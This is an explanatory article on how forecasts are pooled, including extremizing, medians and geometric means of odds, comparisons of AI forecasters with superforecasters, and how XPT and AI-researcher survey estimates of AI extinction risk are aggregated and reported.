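Moving a forecast away from 50% makes sense if the forecasters would all have said 50% before looking at their separate evidence. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as a move directly away from a prior probability. Satopää and Ungar (2015) take the same approach for forecasts of quantities, moving the weighted average away from the typical value rather than towards the nearest end of the scale. With a baseline whose log odds are $b$, an average of the forecasters' log odds $m$ and a factor $d$, the formula is

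$$\text{extremized log odds} = b + d\,(m - b)$$

In Sevilla's test, 36% of the questions resolved "yes", and using that share as the baseline gave the best scores in the table. Sevilla acknowledged that this was a kind of cheating, since nobody could have known the exact share in advance, though it seemed fairly stable over time.

For small probabilities, the baseline can matter more than the choice of pooling formula. The five extinction forecasts of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50% have a geometric mean of odds of 2.9%. Here is what a factor of 1.5 does to it:

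| Baseline | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 13.9% |

Extremizing lowers the forecast to 0.5% if the forecasters began at even odds, because their evidence then made them less worried. It raises the forecast to 4.8% if they began at 1%, because their evidence then made them more worried. If they began at 0.1%, the extremized forecast is higher than even the plain mean of 12.6%.

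Metaculus can look up how often its past questions resolved "yes", but there is no comparable record for human extinction. A commenter on Sevilla's proposal suggested using an earlier pooled forecast on the same question as the baseline instead or, for experts, a forecast from well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and have done little research. Both can be tested on ordinary questions. But people disagree about the starting point for AI risk as well as the evidence, so extremizing would mean settling part of the dispute before pooling anyone's forecast.

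### Current practice and pooled AI forecasts

Metaculus still uses the recency-weighted median for yes/no questions. This median is simpler than the best methods in the 2021 tests, but it scored close to the geometric mean of odds on the later questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, describes its method in general terms as a team-based process that aggregates forecasts.

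AI systems have provided new tests of pooling, because hundreds of them can answer the same questions. In early 2026, Metaculus compared teams drawn from 173 AI forecasters with a team of ten professional human forecasters, using each team's median forecast. It chose the AI teams by their accuracy on separate questions. A score of zero meant that the AI forecasts were as accurate as the professionals', and a negative score meant that they were less accurate. On the 99 questions both groups answered, the top AI system alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and performance levelled off at about 50 members.

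The same pattern appeared that summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best AI forecasters scored −0.26 as a team, statistically indistinguishable from the humans, while all 274 together scored −12.08. The median protects a pool from a few bad forecasts, but not when most of the forecasters are weak. Choosing ten good forecasters is a crude form of performance weighting that gives everyone else a weight of zero. It made far more difference here than any choice of formula did in the 2021 tests.

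Some AI systems pool forecasts without a fixed formula. A system from the company Cassi AI collects forecasts from several models, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. In principle, this method could account for two forecasts resting on the same evidence, which no formula can do, because the reasoning shows what evidence each forecast used.

### The superforecaster median on ForecastBench

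Cassi's system is also central to a dispute about what a pooled human forecast represents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, compares AI systems with the median of a group of superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found the superforecasters still modestly ahead. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

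Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its own project's experiments found that teams beat individuals. Pooling forecasts from people who cannot exchange evidence or revise their estimates leaves out much of what made the project's forecasts accurate. A commenter on the institute's 2025 announcement thought the comparison was instead unfair to AI, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

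In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the scores and found that the 39 superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions with known answers, compared with 0.100 for the market price. Of 527 entries on the benchmark, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none beat it convincingly after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to doing so. But the forecasters had all seen an earlier market price, and some superforecasters mentioned it in their reasoning. Their median therefore combines 39 judgements that share important evidence, which weakens the case for extremizing it.

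### From ordinary questions to very small probabilities

The 2021 Metaculus forecasts were recorded as whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so they can't show whether a forecast as low as the 0.1% in the extinction example should lower the pooled number as much as it does under the geometric mean of odds. The published scores also average over all questions, including the many on which people roughly agreed. One commenter asked Simon M to repeat the test on questions with wide disagreement, which would be more relevant to AI risk.

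Even with better data, testing forecasts of unlikely events would take many questions. Suppose one method gives 1% and another gives 0.1% on each of a hundred unrelated questions. The chance that none of the events happens is 37% if 1% is right and 90% if 0.1% is right, so seeing no events would favour the lower number only weakly. A reliable test would need a thousand or more questions. When an event does not happen, the Brier scores of the two forecasts differ by only 0.0001, about a sixtieth of the gap between the mean and the geometric mean of odds in the recency-weighted Metaculus results.

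The evidence for weighting is stronger, but it also depends on the kind of question. Updating helps on short-term questions because news arrives steadily until the answer is known, and accuracy on one set of questions predicts accuracy on similar ones. It is uncertain whether the skill extends to unusual questions, even for AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. A good record on elections and interest rates is some reason to trust a person's forecast of extinction, but it is much weaker evidence than a long record on rare disasters, which nobody has.

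## How have estimates of extinction from AI been pooled and reported?

The most detailed forecasts of human extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them, with prizes for the most useful explanations. AI extinction meant that AI had killed everyone or reduced the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians:

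| AI extinction by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The institute reports a separate median for each group, so it does not have to decide how much weight to give each group. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times for 2100.

How much closer the debate brought the groups depends on the scale. Before any discussion, the medians of their private forecasts for 2100 were 0.5% and 6%. By the end, the gap had roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but had shrunk by less than a fifth in log odds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, draws a similar contrast between ratios and percentage points in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), and thinks there was little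 convergence overall. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

### One number for the whole tournament

The institute published the individual forecasts, so anyone can pool them in other ways. One reanalysis converted each of the 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into a constant annual risk and dropped seven forecasts of exactly 0%. The last column below shows the pooled annual risks converted back into total risks for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

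| | Annual risk | Implied total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.43% |

The mean annual risk is 22 times the geometric mean of odds. In the earlier example with five forecasts between 0.1% and 50%, the ratio was about four. The XPT forecasts were much further apart, and even without the zeros, the lowest total was about one in 100 billion and the highest about 92%. The very low forecasts pull the geometric mean of odds below the median.

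All three numbers also depend on whom the institute recruited. There were three times as many superforecasters as AI experts, so counting everyone equally gives the superforecasters three times the influence, although nobody chose that ratio to reflect who knows more.

### What to do with the zeros

Six of the seven people who answered 0% were superforecasters. The reanalysis excluded the 0% answers on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, though its author supposed that these people meant an astronomically low probability. If so, excluding them removes some of the most sceptical forecasters and makes the group look more worried than it was.

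Keeping them requires choosing a number to replace each zero. This is how the choice changes the geometric mean of odds, again converted from an annual risk to a total:

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Implied total by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.43% |
| Replace each with one in a million | 0.30% |
| Replace each with the lowest other forecast, about one in 100 billion | 0.18% |
| Keep them as 0% | 0% |

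About 4% of the forecasters answered zero, and those answers can more than halve the geometric mean of odds or reduce it to zero, depending on how an analyst interprets them. Including the zeros lowers the arithmetic mean only from 8.9% to 8.6%, and the median can be calculated without replacing them. Anyone who reports a geometric mean of odds for such data should say how many zeros there were and how they were handled.

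### Annual risks and totals

Pooling annual risks can give a different answer from pooling totals. If $R$ is the total risk over 78 years, the constant annual risk $a$ that produces it is

$$a = 1-(1-R)^{1/78}$$

Suppose one person forecasts a total risk of 1% and another forecasts 90%. Their annual risks are 0.013% and 2.91%.

| | Pool the totals | Pool the annual risks, then convert |
|---|---|---|
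| Mean | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% | 14.2% |

The higher total is 90 times the lower one, but the higher annual risk is 226 times the lower one, so using annual risks gives the worried person even more influence over the mean. It gives that person less influence over the geometric mean of odds, because odds grow very quickly near the top of the scale. A total of 90% is in that range, but an annual risk of 2.91% is far below it.

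Averaging annual risks instead of totals makes little difference if every forecaster's total is low. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% have a mean of 5.05%, while averaging their annual risks implies a total of about 5.2%. Some XPT forecasts were far higher than 10%, so the implied mean of 8.9% overstates the mean of the original totals.

The median of an odd number of forecasts avoids the problem, as it does with Bayesian updating, because the forecasts stay in the same order. With an even number, such as the 156 forecasts left after removing the zeros, the median is halfway between the two middle forecasts, so it can depend slightly on the scale.

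A constant annual risk also poorly describes what the forecasters believed. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread evenly over the period, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%, but their median for 2030 was nearly 400 times lower.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The XPT included only a few dozen AI experts. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked random subsets differently worded questions about humanity's extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

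| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but its mean and median were both higher. Each researcher saw only one of these questions, so no one had to reconcile the two probabilities. The median for the second question was double that for the first, while the mean was a fifth higher, perhaps because people favour round numbers and the median jumps from one to the next. Adding a 100-year limit to the first question lowered the mean but not the median.

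In a broader question, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, as in two of the direct questions, but the mean was only 9%. The mean had fallen from 14% in the 2022 survey while the median had changed little, so reporting only the mean would have suggested growing optimism.

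Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. That could be a reason to give more weight to people who have studied the subject, but people who were already worried are more likely to study it.

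Small groups with a special interest in the subject give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for people working on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports still higher estimates from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean was 50.5% and their median answer was in the 40–60% band. The mean and median are close, but the audience had chosen to attend and isn't representative of AI researchers.

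Newer expert forecasts are often conditional on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe of this size, with no condition on progress, but they were a different group of experts.

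Turning LEAP's conditional forecasts into one number requires a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the panel's earlier figure of 23% for rapid progress as a probability. But the question had asked people to predict the panel's own later judgement, and the institute corrected its report, according to an update in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. Even with a probability for every scenario, a weighted average of the conditional medians may not equal the median of the experts' overall forecasts, because a different person can have the median forecast each time.

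### Leading with the median or the mean

The median's main advantage is that a few careless or insincere answers barely affect it. Some XPT participants later complained, for example, that others had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. In a survey, somebody who types 50 instead of 0.5 adds almost half a percentage point to the mean of a hundred answers. A commenter on Morris says the median also limits the effect of a few absurdly low probabilities given by mistake.

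Careless answers are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% in Grace and colleagues' survey. If everyone else had answered 5%, about one respondent in eight would have had to enter 100% by mistake. The lower half of the answers can't average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27%. Reporting only the median would hide how worried many of these researchers were.

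The mean also suits decisions about expected losses, as in Ord's gamble example. If the amount society would pay to reduce a risk is proportional to its probability, a large minority who put that probability above 25% should affect the amount even if the median estimate is 5%. But the mean doesn't show how much sceptics disagree.

The median has its own weakness, which is that one extra person can change it greatly when a group splits into two camps of equal size. After the XPT, the institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. If the camps were equal in size and everyone gave their own camp's figure, the median would be 12.6%, halfway between the two figures. One extra sceptic would reduce it to 0.1%, and one extra concerned person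 would raise it to 25%. In either case, the mean would stay near 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds near 1.8%.

Much of this disagreement was about timing. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, at 40% over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The mean of those two figures is 35% and their geometric mean of odds is 34.8%, so the choice of formula hardly matters for the long-term question, although it does for the short-term one.

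### What a confidence interval describes

Reports often print a 95% confidence interval around a median. The interval shows only how precisely the survey estimates the group's median, though readers can easily take it for the range in which the group thinks the true risk lies. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter was surprised that the XPT's intervals for total extinction risk were so narrow, with the upper end only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Another commenter explained that the intervals do not reflect each forecaster's uncertainty.

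With 88 forecasters, a standard 95% interval for the median runs from roughly the 35th-lowest forecast to the 54th. The other 68 forecasts could be far more extreme without changing it. With the 1,321 researchers who answered the first of Grace and colleagues' questions, the interval would cover only about the middle 6% of answers. The interval narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues note that the interval for their survey's forecasts of when AI will outperform humans at every task was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged.

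Percentiles of the individual forecasts better show how much forecasters disagree. In the XPT reanalysis, the 95th percentile of annual AI extinction risk was nearly half a million times the 5th, even excluding forecasts of zero.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The institute then showed them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

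The format and the examples changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. One commenter on the XPT announcement thought that people associate percentages with ordinary events and "1 in X" with lotteries, while another expected the examples to have the larger effect. A follow-up survey partly supports the second view. When the institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been using it to mean "very unlikely" rather than a particular probability.

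Switching between the mean and the geometric mean of odds changed the XPT result by a factor of 22, but the format of the question had a far larger effect. Pooling cancels errors that differ from person to person, whereas the format moves most people's answers in the same direction, so no pooling formula can correct for it.

Superforecasters and experts are probably less suggestible than the public. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, pointed out that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are more used to probabilities. But as of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tested either group in this way. Even a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would multiply or divide their medians by 600.

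### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. On those questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is good evidence for pooling in general, but not for choosing the median over other formulas. Extending existing trends was at least as accurate as the median.

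Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. They gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

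Weighting people by track record would therefore favor the experts if only the AI questions counted, and would make little difference between the groups if all 38 questions counted. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and predicting test scores is a different task from predicting extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the institute found no significant correlation between a participant's accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

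Weighting forecasters by how well they predicted other participants' forecasts would lower the estimate. The XPT used this method, called reciprocal scoring, to reward participants on questions beyond 2030. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Hadshar warns that the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting each other, possibly as members of a small community that often discusses forecasts.

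Forecasters who worry about AI can also be accurate about its near future. Three quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from advanced AI. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, but they may not show which side is more accurate either, because people who disagreed strongly about extinction often gave similar answers to the short-run questions.
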